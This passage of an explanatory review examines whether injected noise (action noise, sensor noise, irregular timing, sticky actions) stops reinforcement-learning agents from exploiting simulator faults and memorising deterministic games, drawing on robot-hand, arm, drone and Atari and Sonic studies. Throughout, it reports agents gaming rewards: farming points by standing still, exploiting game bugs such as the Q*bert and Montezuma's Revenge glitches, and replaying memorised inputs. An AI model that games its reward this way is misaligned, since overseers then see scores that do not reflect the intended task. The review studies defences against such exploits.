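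The step from 1.00 to 1.15 is more relevant. The simulated score fell by 227 and the real score rose by 224, which is what we would expect if the extra randomness had spoiled a trick that worked only in the simulator. But less predictable fireballs might also have been better practice. Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often the agents suppressed fireballs at each temperature, which would have helped distinguish the two explanations. They also seem to have tested only one agent per temperature. A hundred episodes are enough to show that two particular agents differ, but a second training run at 1.15 might have produced a worse agent.

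At 1.30 the simulated and real scores nearly agreed, but the real score was lower than at 1.00 or 1.15. A simulator can therefore predict an agent's score well without producing the best agent.

### Randomising the learned simulator itself

The improvement at higher temperatures may also be hard to repeat. Wellmer and Kwok (2021) worked on the same Doom task in *Dropout's Dream Land* and report that they could not reproduce the temperature results. Their agent, trained in an ordinary learned simulator, scored 849 in the real game, close to the 868 at a temperature of 1.00.

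Another experiment used a different kind of randomness, called dropout. At every step, the program switched off a random tenth of the predicting network's inputs and internal units. This also adds noise to the dynamics, because the agent faces a slightly different simulator each time. The agent scored 933 in real Doom. In a car-racing game, dropout raised the real score from 399 to 625.

The racing game also gives a cleaner comparison than the temperature table. Wellmer and Kwok took a simulator that had learned with dropout and trained one agent in it with dropout off and another with dropout on. The first scored −36 in the real game, hardly better than random driving at −50, while the second scored 625. As they increased the dropout rate, the simulator's predictions became less accurate but the agents did better in the real games, up to a rate between 10% and 20%. The gain therefore didn't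 come from a more realistic simulator. Wellmer and Kwok suspect that an agent can easily exploit a single, rather inaccurate simulator but not one that constantly changes. They infer this from the scores and don't describe what the failed agent had learned to do.

Changing the dropout at every step worked better in Doom than changing it once per episode, with scores of 933 and 786. In racing the scores were 625 and 601, too close to separate over 100 episodes. But when the researchers trained two separate simulators and switched between them at random, switching at every step scored −78 in racing, while switching once per episode scored 398. Each simulator kept its memory in its own format, so the one taking over could not correctly use what the other had stored.

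They also added plain random noise to the compressed picture at every step, the closest these experiments came to observation noise. The racing score rose from 399 to 455 with a noise variance of 0.01, but fell to 147 with a variance of 1.

### Action noise on its own

Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) varied action noise by itself in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*. They evolved controllers for three simulated robots (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner and a four-legged "ant"), with ten runs per setting. At every step they added random errors to the joint commands, with a variance of 0.01, 0.3 or 0.6.

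One version of the reward included a point per step for staying upright. A robot could collect about 1,000 points by standing still for all 1,000 steps, and many runs with little noise ended that way. Fewer runs did with a noise variance of 0.3. The resulting robots scored better even when the researchers tested them at 0.01, so the noise had changed what they learned. The scores differed between noise settings for the hopper and the ant, but the result for the runner narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold.

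Standing still exploits the reward and involves no error in the physics, so this is only indirect evidence about physics exploits. Carvalho and Nolfi also report scores that exclude the runs that got stuck. They explain that noisy scores occasionally let a weaker candidate survive selection, which helps the search escape a dead end. This explanation doesn't involve tolerance windows. Noise could make a physics exploit less common in the same way, by helping the search find something better, even if the exploit tolerated the noise.

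### Recent work on exploitation

Two papers also vary action noise separately. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with observation noise on simulated robots, and *SafeExplorer* (2026) retrains a running robot at several noise levels with ten random seeds each. Both measure performance, but neither starts from a known fault in the simulator. A lower score could mean either that an exploit had stopped working or that running without one had become harder.

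Research on learned simulators deals with exploitation more directly, but uses different remedies and measurements. *RENEW* (2026) tries to repair exploitable simulators using preferences. *Dream-MPC* (2026) measures exploitation as the gap between the score a learned simulator predicts and the score the agent gets. On one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, the gap was small across three random seeds with ten test episodes each. That analysis doesn't compare noise levels, so there still appears to be no count of physics exploits with and without action noise.

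*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a precise definition that such a count could use. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) but J_real(π′) > J_real(π)

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists in tasks with a finite number of states and actions, provided that policies may change their behaviour over time. The only exceptions are when the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or when all policies score the same in the simulator or in reality.

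A simulator with action noise is still imperfect, so the theorem applies to it. Noise can change which policies the simulator ranks wrongly without correcting the whole ranking. Many of the remaining errors may be harmless, because the definition includes wrong rankings between two bad policies that training would never choose. A useful count of errors would have to cover the policies that training produces.

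## Tests on real robots that remove one kind of noise at a time

A real robot does not have the simulator's faults, so a policy that depends on one should do badly on hardware, even if nobody has identified the fault. To test what noise contributes, researchers can train one policy with all the randomness they normally use and others that each leave out one kind, then run them all on the same robot.

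The results are hard to interpret because robots also fail for many other reasons. Aljalbout and colleagues list batteries whose voltage drops under load, filters hidden in the motors' firmware, messages that arrive late, worn parts, and safety systems that the simulator leaves out. A policy that never met a late message in training may fail on the robot even though what it learned was physically sound. Noise in training could have helped that policy just by exposing it to such conditions. So when removing noise makes a robot fail, the policy may have been exploiting a fault in the simulator, or it may only have lacked that exposure. Telling these apart requires examining what the policy did in the simulator, which researchers seldom report. Success is easier to interpret, since a policy that works on the robot can't depend heavily on a fault that the robot doesn't have.

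### OpenAI's robot hand

In the best-known test of this kind, OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a Shadow Dexterous Hand, which has five fingers and 24 joints. The hand had to bring the block within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of a target orientation, and then received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or reached 50 targets. The policy trained entirely in the MuJoCo simulator, with a model that the researchers knew was rough. For example, tendons move the real fingers, but the simulated motors turned the joints directly.

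The policy issued 20 joint commands every 80 milliseconds. The simulator added three errors to each command: per-step noise with a standard deviation of 5% of the command's range, a per-episode offset of 1.5%, and another per-step error proportional to the command. The policy chose each command from 11 levels, so the standard deviation of the 5% noise was about half the distance between levels. About a third of the time, that noise would have pushed a command closer to a neighbouring level than to the chosen one. Relative to the range, it is five times the noise that Pei and colleagues add to their hand's commands. A moving average also smoothed the commands, which would have weakened the noise if the smoothing came after the noise was added.

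Each actuator had a 50% chance of responding one full step (80 milliseconds) late for an entire episode. Readings of the block's position had an offset of 5 millimetres and per-step noise of 1 millimetre, and readings of its orientation had an offset and per-step noise of 0.1 radians each. Occasionally, a fingertip's reading froze for a second, to imitate the real motion-capture system losing a marker.

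The simulator also varied the length of its physics steps. Each command lasted ten steps, and each step took 8 milliseconds plus a random extra drawn from an exponential distribution. The average extra was between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds and stayed the same throughout an episode. Commands therefore lasted 1 to 8 milliseconds longer than planned on average, and their length varied within an episode with a standard deviation of about 0.3 to 2.5 milliseconds.

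These random step lengths are a form of control jitter, but they also disturb the physics. A fingertip moving at 1 metre a second can sink up to 8 millimetres into the block before the simulator detects the contact, and that depth varies with the step length even when the policy repeats its movement exactly. An exploit that depends on an exact overlap could therefore fail because of the altered physics as well as the altered timing.

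### What happened without each group

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained five policies. One was trained with every kind of randomness. Three others each lacked one kind, either observation noise, random physics (such as varying masses and friction) or a group called unmodelled effects, and the fifth lacked all three. Each policy had ten trials on the robot, interleaved so that gradual wear would affect all five about equally. At another time, the researchers replaced the motion-capture readings of the block with estimates from three ordinary cameras.

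| Left out of training | Block tracked by | Median targets in a row | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Motion capture | 13 | 18.8 |
| Observation noise | Motion capture | 8.5 | 15.1 |
| Unmodelled effects | Motion capture | 2 | 3.5 |
| Random physics | Motion capture | 2 | 3.5 |
| All of these | Motion capture | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing | Cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Observation noise | Cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 |

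Action noise is one of the unmodelled effects, along with delays, slack in the tendons, lost markers and small random forces on the block. Leaving out the whole group reduced the median from 13 to 2. A rank test on the individual trials gives a p-value of about 0.01, so these two policies almost certainly differed. But the researchers never removed action noise on its own. The real hand has a lot of slack and some delay, and a policy trained without either could fail without exploiting anything. The description of the group doesn't mention the random step lengths, so it is unclear which policies trained with them.

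Training with observation noise made little difference under motion capture, which is accurate to about 20 micrometres. The median was 13 with the noise and 8.5 without it, but the same test gives a p-value of about 0.8. With camera estimates, which were off by 9 millimetres on average, the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5 when the noise was removed (p-value about 0.08). Andrychowicz and colleagues expected training with noise to matter more when the readings are inaccurate.

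If the policy trained without observation noise had depended on a fault in the simulator, it would have done badly even with good tracking. It did fairly well, so observation noise seems to have made the policy robust to bad readings without removing any important exploit.

Even the policy trained with everything had a median of 50 in simulation and only 13 on the robot. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the edge of the object sometimes caught in a screw hole that the simulated hand didn't have. The real hand also often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down.

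### The cost of training the hand

Learning to rotate the block took about 3 years of simulated experience with no randomness and about 100 years with every kind of randomness included. On 6,144 CPU cores and eight GPUs, these runs took 1.5 hours and 50 hours respectively. Observation noise probably explains little of the difference, because training was slow without it too. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute most of the training time to learning to cope with varied physics.

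Their policy has a memory, which helps it adapt. It reached a median of 13 targets on the robot, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory, though the researchers tested the two at different times. After five seconds of handling a simulated block, the memory's contents predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases. The policy can presumably also detect which joints are responding late, so delays and offsets that last a whole episode are probably a weaker defence against exploits than per-step noise.

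### An arm that needed irregular timing

The strongest hardware evidence for control jitter is a year older. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated Fetch robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. A command normally lasted 40 milliseconds, and the simulator lengthened each one by a random amount, which averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds depending on the episode. At each step, the simulator also added noise to the readings equal to 5% of each quantity's usual variation.

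The real arm succeeded in 25 of 28 trials when training included all the noise and variation. It succeeded in 5 of 17 when trained with regular timing, and in 3 of 12 when trained without observation noise. Fixing physical properties reduced success less. The arm succeeded in 13 of 27 trials when training used a single value for the puck's friction, and in 14 of 22 when it used fixed masses for the arm's links.

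Peng and colleagues conclude that policies have to tolerate the real controller's latency and sensor noise. They mention that policies tend to exploit simulators as a reason for randomising, but they don't describe what the policies trained with regular timing had learned. They also did little to calibrate the simulator. When they sent the same target movements to the simulated and real arms, the joints followed noticeably different paths, so a policy could fail on the real arm without having learned an exploit.

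The result for observation noise seems to conflict with the one from OpenAI's hand. Both teams used the same brand of motion capture, yet leaving out the noise ruined the arm's performance and barely affected the hand's. This may be because the hand's policy received only positions and orientations, while the arm's policy also received the velocities of the joints and the puck. Small position errors become large velocity errors over short intervals, so the arm's readings may have been much noisier than the accuracy of its tracking system suggests.

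### Noise that grows during training

Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), in *DeXtreme*, repeated the block task with a cheaper four-fingered hand, ordinary cameras and a different simulator. They add both a per-episode offset and per-step noise to commands and readings. Each has its own variance,

variance = exp(a²) − 1

where a differs between simulated copies of the hand. For small a, the standard deviation is almost equal to a.

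An automatic procedure decides how large *a* can be. Training starts with *a* between 0 and 0.04. Some copies run at the edge of the range, and the range widens if the policy averages more than 20 successes in a row there and narrows if it averages fewer than 5. For per-step action noise, the upper limit rose twelvefold to 0.48. The procedure adjusts friction and several other physical properties in the same way.

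This partly answers the complaint by Mouret and colleagues that somebody has to choose the noise by hand. It should also discourage brittle exploits. The noise keeps growing while the policy succeeds, so a policy that relies on a narrow tolerance window should eventually start to fail, and training would then push it towards a different strategy. An exploit with a wide window would survive, because a simulated success counts towards the threshold even if it comes from an exploit.

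Handa and colleagues wanted some of the simulated copies to have no noise, so that the policy would practise for real use, where nobody adds artificial noise. As printed, their formula gives exactly zero noise only when a is zero, but if a is spread evenly between 0 and 0.48, about a fifth of the copies have a standard deviation below 0.1. The researchers say previous work had overlooked the noise-free case, although in 1997 Jakobi had proposed varying the strength of the noise between trials. Either approach would penalise a controller that, like the light seeker, stalled without noise.

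The simulator also varies the timing. The policy acts 30 times a second. By the end of training, the simulator repeats the previous command up to 31% of the time, delays commands by up to 1.5 steps for whole episodes, and updates the block's position only every one to six steps. It also occasionally replaces the block's position and orientation with random ones, because the camera system sometimes makes sudden errors.

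Handa and colleagues call the randomness in commands and readings critical to performance on the robot, but they didn't remove its parts one at a time. They compared only automatic ranges with ranges set by hand. In ten trials on each of three days, the median number of successes in a row was 14, 20.5 and 12 for the policy with automatic ranges, and 14.5, 9.5 and 9.5 for the policy with hand-set ranges.

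These figures are also a reason for caution about the OpenAI ablation. The median for a single policy changed from 12 to 20.5 between days. Handa and colleagues also found that policies trained with identical settings but different random seeds performed quite differently on the robot. They suspect that many policies do equally well in simulation but not in reality. OpenAI trained only one policy for each condition, so luck in training could explain a difference such as 13 against 8.5, though it would less easily explain a fall from 13 to 2.

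### A direct claim about exploits

In *Bi-Manual Manipulation and Attachment via Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kataoka, Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues trained two robot arms to pick up blocks and join them by their magnets. The simulator added noise to the readings of the blocks' positions (10 millimetres) and orientations (0.025 radians). Unlike the other hardware studies, the paper claims that this noise stops the policy from learning very agile movements that exploit peculiarities of the simulated physics.

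They didn't test this separately. They compared a policy trained with all their changes to the simulator with one trained with none of them. The changes also included limits on how fast the joints could move and accelerate, a penalty for excessive force, and noise on the joints' accelerations. In 20 real trials per policy, the results were:

| Task | With all the changes | With none |
|---|---|---|
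| Carry a block to a point in the air | 20 | 1 |
| Join two blocks | 13 | 0 |

The policy trained without the changes commanded movements that were too aggressive for the real arm to follow. A limit on acceleration alone could have prevented that. Noisy readings favour weaker responses, so the claim about noise is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much the noise contributed. Kataoka and colleagues also don't name a particular fault that the aggressive movements exploited. With the changes, the joining task took 1.8 billion training steps to reach 90% success in simulation, compared with 280 million without them.

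*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), about a two-legged robot called Bolt, makes a similar claim. The paper randomises the physics partly to prevent simulator-specific exploits. It adds noise for a different reason, to keep the policy from relying on overly precise readings.

*Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) reports that a real four-legged Laikago robot walked with several gaits and speeds, and withstood common disturbances, after training in a simulator with fixed dynamics. The paper recommends randomising only when tests in a second simulator show it is needed. A policy trained in an imperfect simulator evidently doesn't always depend on the imperfections. But the finding is about physical properties such as mass and friction, so it doesn't show that noise could also have been left out of training.

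### Random forces in place of random physics

Noise can also replace random physics. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested a method called random force injection on a Sawyer robot arm. It keeps every mass and friction value fixed and adds a random force to the moving parts at each time step. In simplified form,

mass × acceleration = usual forces + random force

The random force averages zero and is redrawn every time. Using it means choosing 7 to 13 force ranges, depending on the task, whereas the researchers' version of domain randomisation had 31 to 67 parameters. They tuned the forces in a few hours, compared with several days for domain randomisation.

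A random force applied at the arm's joints resembles action noise because it acts where the motors do. Random forces can also disturb an object that the robot isn't touching, which action noise cannot do.

The arm had to reach a point just above a table, push a puck to a goal, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a goal. For policies without memory, the successes on the real arm were:

| Added in training | Reaching (of 21) | Pushing (of 21) | Sliding (of 7) |
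|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| Random forces | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Random forces, observation noise and delays | 15 | 8 | 0 |

Failing on hardware is weak evidence of an exploit. In simulation, the policy trained with nothing added succeeded every time at all three tasks, but on the robot its success rate fell to 19%. An exploit would produce such a drop, but so could a modest error in the simulated motors, because the arm had to stop within 1 centimetre of the goal. Moving a gripper to a point in the air also offers very little to exploit, yet the arm failed at that as often as it failed at pushing.

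Random forces had the most successes in every task, but Valassakis and colleagues see no strong overall winner because random forces didn't always earn the highest reward in their detailed results. They conclude that random forces work at least as well as domain randomisation when there is little time for tuning. Their domain randomisation included action and observation noise, so both methods in the comparison added noise.

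Adding observation noise and delays to the random forces reduced successes at pushing from 17 to 8, the opposite of what Peng and colleagues found with their puck. Valassakis and colleagues suspect that the added noise needed more tuning. In the sliding task, the added noise made the arm move more cautiously, so the object fell off the plate in 1 of 7 trials instead of 4, but the object never reached the goal. Memory didn't help this arm as it had helped OpenAI's hand. With random forces, a policy with memory reached the point in only 2 of 21 trials, perhaps because episodes of 6 to 8 seconds left it too little time to adapt.

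Researchers later extended random force injection for legged robots by adding an offset to the joint torques that lasts a whole episode. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compares this extended version with domain randomisation on a humanoid. One test switched off the artificial forces, as would happen on a real robot, but kept the sensor noise and occasional pushes. The humanoids trained with random forces did worse than those trained with domain randomisation. Policies from two of the training runs collapsed, one after 12 seconds and the other after 52.

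The paper attributes this to the mismatch between training and testing. If that is right, the policies had come to depend on the forces they trained with, which noise-free copies should prevent. The ranking changed when the test gave the joints a stiffness that training had not covered. The humanoid then stood still after training with domain randomisation, and walked at 0.06 metres a second after training with random forces. It reached 0.36 with the paper's own method, in which a neural network produces disturbances that depend on the robot's state. The target was about 0.8, so none of the policies walked well.

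### Ablations from 2026

*Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* tests what action noise can do in a very crude simulator.

This 2026 paper represents a two-legged NAO robot as a single point moving through a maze. One baseline adds only random errors and random scaling of up to 10% to the commands. In tests on the real robot, with three training runs and 20 trials for each, this baseline did worse than methods that used past readings. Action noise alone evidently compensated poorly for the slipping feet, slow motors and drifting position estimates that the point model leaves out.

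*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trains a policy that uses the positions of objects to correct the commands of a larger robot model. It tests the effects of hiding those positions at random during training and of adding noise by removing each separately. Hiding positions helped transfer the most, because real detectors sometimes lose an object. Adding noise helped with tasks that had tight tolerances, where a small real error does the most damage. The two together worked best.

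Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, trained a quadrotor to tilt and fly through a narrow slot with 5 centimetres to spare on either side. In the ablation, they removed one kind of randomness at a time: random forces, variation in how strongly the drone responded to commands, or variation in the control delay. They tested this on a real drone in open space and fed it computer-generated images of the slot, which avoided many crashes.

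For the policy that flew by camera, removing the random forces or the varied response sharply reduced the success rate when the slot was tilted by 60 or 80 degrees. Removing the varied delay made little difference as long as the other two remained. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the drone's short delay of about 20 milliseconds, which lets the next few commands correct any error. The short delay may also explain why irregular timing mattered much less for the drone than for the arm that Peng and colleagues used, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

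The drone was trained in two stages. First, a policy given the drone's exact position learned from rewards, and then a camera policy learned to imitate it. Only the first stage could have rewarded a policy for exploiting faults in the simulator. The large losses came from removing randomness in the second stage, since every camera policy in the ablation imitated a policy trained with both random forces and varied responses. Removing any one kind of randomness from the first stage had little effect on the real flights, though the remaining kinds may have made up for the missing one.

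## Video games: repeated actions and irregular frame timing

An emulated video game can repeat exactly, unlike trials on a real robot, which always vary a little. Researchers who trained agents on old console games found that some methods scored well just by replaying a memorised sequence of button presses, so they made the timing of the controls slightly random, which is a form of control jitter.

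### Playing from memory

The Arcade Learning Environment lets an agent play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console, by watching the screen and choosing which buttons to press. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the console had no source of randomness and that the emulator starts each game in the same state every time. The final score therefore depends only on the sequence of button presses, so an agent can search for a good sequence, store it, and replay it without looking at the screen.

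*Frog Soup* (2025) describes such a search in the game Frogger. The program copied the game at every frame and tried each of the five available moves. Within 90 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, it found a way across the road and two rows into the river.

Machado and colleagues tested a more general memoriser called the Brute. It stores the full history of actions and screens in each episode as a branch of a tree. In a deterministic game, trying an action once is enough to learn exactly what it leads to. After each episode, the Brute works backwards from the end and updates the best score it has found from each point. In the next episode it follows the best branch, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

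### Sticky actions

To stop this, Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to the environment. At every frame, the emulator carries out

the agent's new action, with probability 1 − ς

the previous action again, with probability ς

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends ς = 0.25, where ς is the probability that the emulator repeats the previous frame's action instead of the one the agent has chosen. The repeat has an effect only when the agent changes its action. A change takes effect k frames late with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς), so it is on time 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. The average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. Agents usually hold each action for four or five frames, so the game rarely misses an action altogether. With four frames, it misses one change in 256.

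These delays are short, but a long sequence of exact inputs can't survive them. The chance that n changes are all on time is 0.75ⁿ, the same kind of product as in the earlier calculation for exact actions. The table also shows what happens if the sequence tolerates short delays, assuming that the changes are several frames apart:

| Button changes | All must be on time | Each may be one frame late | Each may be two frames late |
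|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 52% | 85% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 28% | 73% |
| 50 | 0.00006% | 4% | 46% |

Sticky actions are much less effective against short glitches. A glitch that needs a single press on exactly the right frame still works three times out of four. If a glitch is worth ten times as much as honest play and a miss earns nothing, attempting it is still the better choice on average when it needs up to eight exact presses.

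### The Brute against agents that learn

Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and two learning methods on five games, with and without sticky actions. DQN uses a neural network to estimate how much future score each action will bring, and Sarsa(λ) does the same with hand-designed features of the screen. Each method trained for 50 million frames under the conditions of its test, and the scores are averages over the last 100 episodes:

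| Game | Brute, without → with | Sarsa(λ), without → with | DQN, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 60% of its score in every game. Sarsa(λ) lost up to a fifth, and DQN's scores hardly changed. Without sticky actions, the Brute had beaten both learning methods at Asterix and Space Invaders, so a researcher who saw only those scores could have mistaken it for the better player.

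The Brute's collapse is partly due to how it stores its experience. One late frame can change the picture on the screen, and the Brute then records the rest of the episode as a new history. It seldom returns to a point it has already recorded, so it can't estimate which actions work on average. A memoriser with simpler records might do better.

A lower score under sticky actions doesn't prove that an agent was memorising. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) tested BYOL-Explore, an agent that seeks out things it can't yet predict, on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps, keys and locked doors. When curiosity was its only reward, the agent made no progress with sticky actions on, probably because it could never learn to predict the random repeats and so kept being rewarded for them. A modified version explored most of the rooms under sticky actions.

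### The alternatives

Many researchers had instead randomised the start of the game, by making the agent wait for up to 30 moves or by starting from a random point in a human's game. Machado and colleagues object that everything after the start remains deterministic. Methods like Brute still do well, and waiting has no effect in Freeway. They warn that an agent can still exploit bugs that need perfectly timed moves, as in Q\*bert.

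Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones disturbs the whole episode, but it can be too harsh. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop can be fatal. Random frame skips, which hold each action for a varying number of frames, disturb only the timing. However, the agent can't react until the action ends, and its next action always takes effect immediately.

Sticky actions also differ from a random delay. A Q\*bert agent about to land on the edge of the pyramid can let go of the joystick, and the old move will probably stop in time. Under a random delay, the old move continues until the delay is over, whatever the agent does.

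However, *STORI* (2025), which classifies kinds of randomness in games, notes that sticky actions affect only what the agent's own actions can influence. A hazard on a fixed timer appears on schedule regardless, so an exploit can still rely on it.

Some researchers still don't always use sticky actions. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for training agents, turns them on by default, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses them for all 57 of its games. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Pong and Freeway runs both with 25% stickiness and with none. For one set of Pong runs without stickiness, the paper notes that the opponent reacts to the agent. A reactive opponent makes the game harder to memorise by accident, but a stored sequence of actions still works if the opponent always reacts the same way.

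### A memoriser that survived in Sonic

OpenAI's benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games uses a milder form of jitter (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018, *Gotta Learn Fast*). The agent chooses an action every four frames, or about 15 times a second. With probability 0.25, the action starts one frame late and the previous action continues for that frame. The delay is never longer than a sixtieth of a second, so a sequence of 50 button changes that tolerates one late frame would always work, compared with 4% of the time under sticky actions.

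Nichol and colleagues included a simple memoriser called JERK, which does not use the screen image. It runs right, jumping now and then, and backs up when it stops making progress. It stores the button sequence that got it furthest in each episode and replays the best sequences more and more often. After three-quarters of its allotted time, it only replays them.

Irregular timing clearly didn't make memorisation useless. JERK averaged 1,904 points on the test levels, while the learning algorithm PPO averaged 1,489. By the end, when JERK was only replaying, it scored 2,307 and PPO scored 1,755. PPO was a weak baseline, with only a million steps to learn each level from scratch. It scored 3,128 when it could practise on other levels first, and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, scored 2,749 without that practice.

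JERK differs from the Brute in how it handles lucky scores. It keeps a running average of the score for each button sequence, regardless of what appears on the screen. If a sequence worked once by chance, its average falls as later replays fail, and JERK switches to another. The jitter therefore led JERK to favour sequences that still work when frames are late, and running right with a few jumps probably works well under those conditions.

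### Glitches, and whether the timing was random

Agents have also found real glitches in these games. Those findings are evidence against noise as a remedy only if the noise was on when the agents found them.

**Q\*bert.** Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) reported the bug described earlier, which produced nearly a million points, in *Back to Basics*. They trained networks with evolution strategies, and the only randomness they added to the game was a wait of up to 30 moves at the start. After the shorter of two training times, each of their three main Q\*bert policies got the same score in all of its 30 test games, so the game evidently didn't vary in any way that mattered.

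The bug was therefore never tested with sticky actions. Even with only the start varying, the network triggered it in just 8 of 30 test games, which suggests that it needs fairly exact conditions. But those eight games raised the policy's average score to 263,242, while the next-best run averaged 16,673. Noise would have had to reduce the bug's success rate from 27% to below 2% for ordinary play to score as well.

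Another of their policies found a trick that seems to depend much less on exact timing. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for a new one, then did it again. A policy that can see the enemy could probably still do this if its jumps came a frame or two late.

OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which launched a competition on the Sonic benchmark, shows a policy trained with PPO slipping through the walls of a level to get further right. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* places the glitch in the game's water zones. The glitch may have survived jitter, since the benchmark's rules require the irregular frame skip, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't state whether the frame skip was on for this agent or how precise the agent had to be.

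The contest also tested agents on levels they had never seen. OpenAI reported that the winners used general learning methods rather than tricks specific to the competition. New levels make a memorised sequence useless, but they don't fix the code that lets the player enter walls. A policy that had learned to use this fault could still use it at similar walls in a new level.

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge called the "treasure room curse". A specific sequence of actions keeps the player in the last room of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. The Go-Explore algorithm first searches a deterministic version of the game. It saves promising positions, returns to them exactly by restoring the emulator's memory, and tries random actions from there. Of 100 searches, 57 completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring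 run used the bug.

Ecoffet and colleagues removed the runs that used the bug before they added any randomness, so they never tested whether the bug would still work with randomness.

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports another bug in the same game. If the player jumps from a rope and touches a certain platform while carrying a key, the game takes the key and awards points. The key later reappears in the first room, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick forever. The description of the bug doesn't mention sticky actions. Sticky actions might make some of the jumps fail, but an agent that survives a failed jump with its key could try again.

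### From a memorised run to a reliable policy

Stopping memorisation is different from stopping a glitch, as Go-Explore's next stage shows. The search produces a list of button presses that works only in the deterministic game. Ecoffet and colleagues then train a neural network to achieve the same result with random waits at the start and sticky actions throughout.

The network begins near the end of the stored run and practises until it scores at least as well as the run did from there. Each time it succeeds, the starting point moves a little earlier, until the network can play from the beginning. This worked in 40% of attempts with a single stored run, and in all five attempts with ten runs from different searches. The policies trained on ten runs completed the first level in 99.8% of test games.

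Replaying those runs with sticky actions would almost certainly have failed, because each run needs a precise sequence of hundreds of actions. But the network chose its actions from what was on the screen, so it could correct for late moves and still behave in much the same way. It would presumably learn to trigger a glitch in the same way, if the screen showed what needed correcting and left enough time to do it. Starting practice just before the reward would make even a difficult trigger easier to learn.

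In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) applied the method to eleven difficult games. In seven of them, the policies trained with sticky actions scored higher than the deterministic search had. Scores fell in three, with the biggest drop in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. The training also improved on the stored runs in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the noise, but they show that a high score from a memorised run often doesn't depend on exact timing.

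Some behaviour can't be made reliable. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent crossing a busy road. A deterministic search will eventually find a way to run between the cars, and will choose it over a longer route across a bridge. With random timing, no policy can get the agent through the traffic safely, however closely the agent watches the cars. Noise should eliminate this kind of behaviour, as it should the spider's route over the lake. Sticky actions would remove a glitch only if it were equally impossible to perform reliably.

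Pitfall has a shortcut that requires much less precise timing. A player who enters a room from the right and soon loses a life restarts on the left, past any hazards in the middle, even if the death comes a few frames late.

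## What noise costs in task performance

With enough noise, almost any brittle exploit stops earning extra reward, but the noise also disturbs the walking, pushing and grasping that the engineer wants. Even the best possible policy scores lower while the noise is on, and learning can take longer or fail. A policy that learned cautious behaviour under noise may also keep it after the noise is removed.

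### Telling the three costs apart

Suppose a robot has to walk beside a drop. Walking along the very edge earns 10 points, and every 10 centimetres of distance from the edge costs 2 points. Action noise makes the robot drift sideways by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and a fall earns nothing. The best distance is then about 11 centimetres. The table compares a policy that keeps this distance with one trained without noise and one that learned badly in the noise and stays 30 centimetres away:

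| Policy | Tested without noise | Tested with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without noise | 10 | 5 |
| Trained well with noise | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained badly with noise | 4 | 4 |

The noise lowers the best achievable score from 10 to 6.7. When there is no noise, the well-trained policy loses 2.2 points because it is still cautious and keeps its distance. The poorly trained policy scores lower in the noisy test than a policy that never trained with noise. This is a sign of failed learning, because training missed a policy that clearly does better in noise.

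Separating the performance losses therefore requires training policies with and without noise, then testing each under both conditions. If the first policy's 10 points came partly from exploiting a simulator fault, some of the drop to 7.8 would be points the defence was meant to remove. The noise-free test should then be run on a real robot or in a simulator without the fault.

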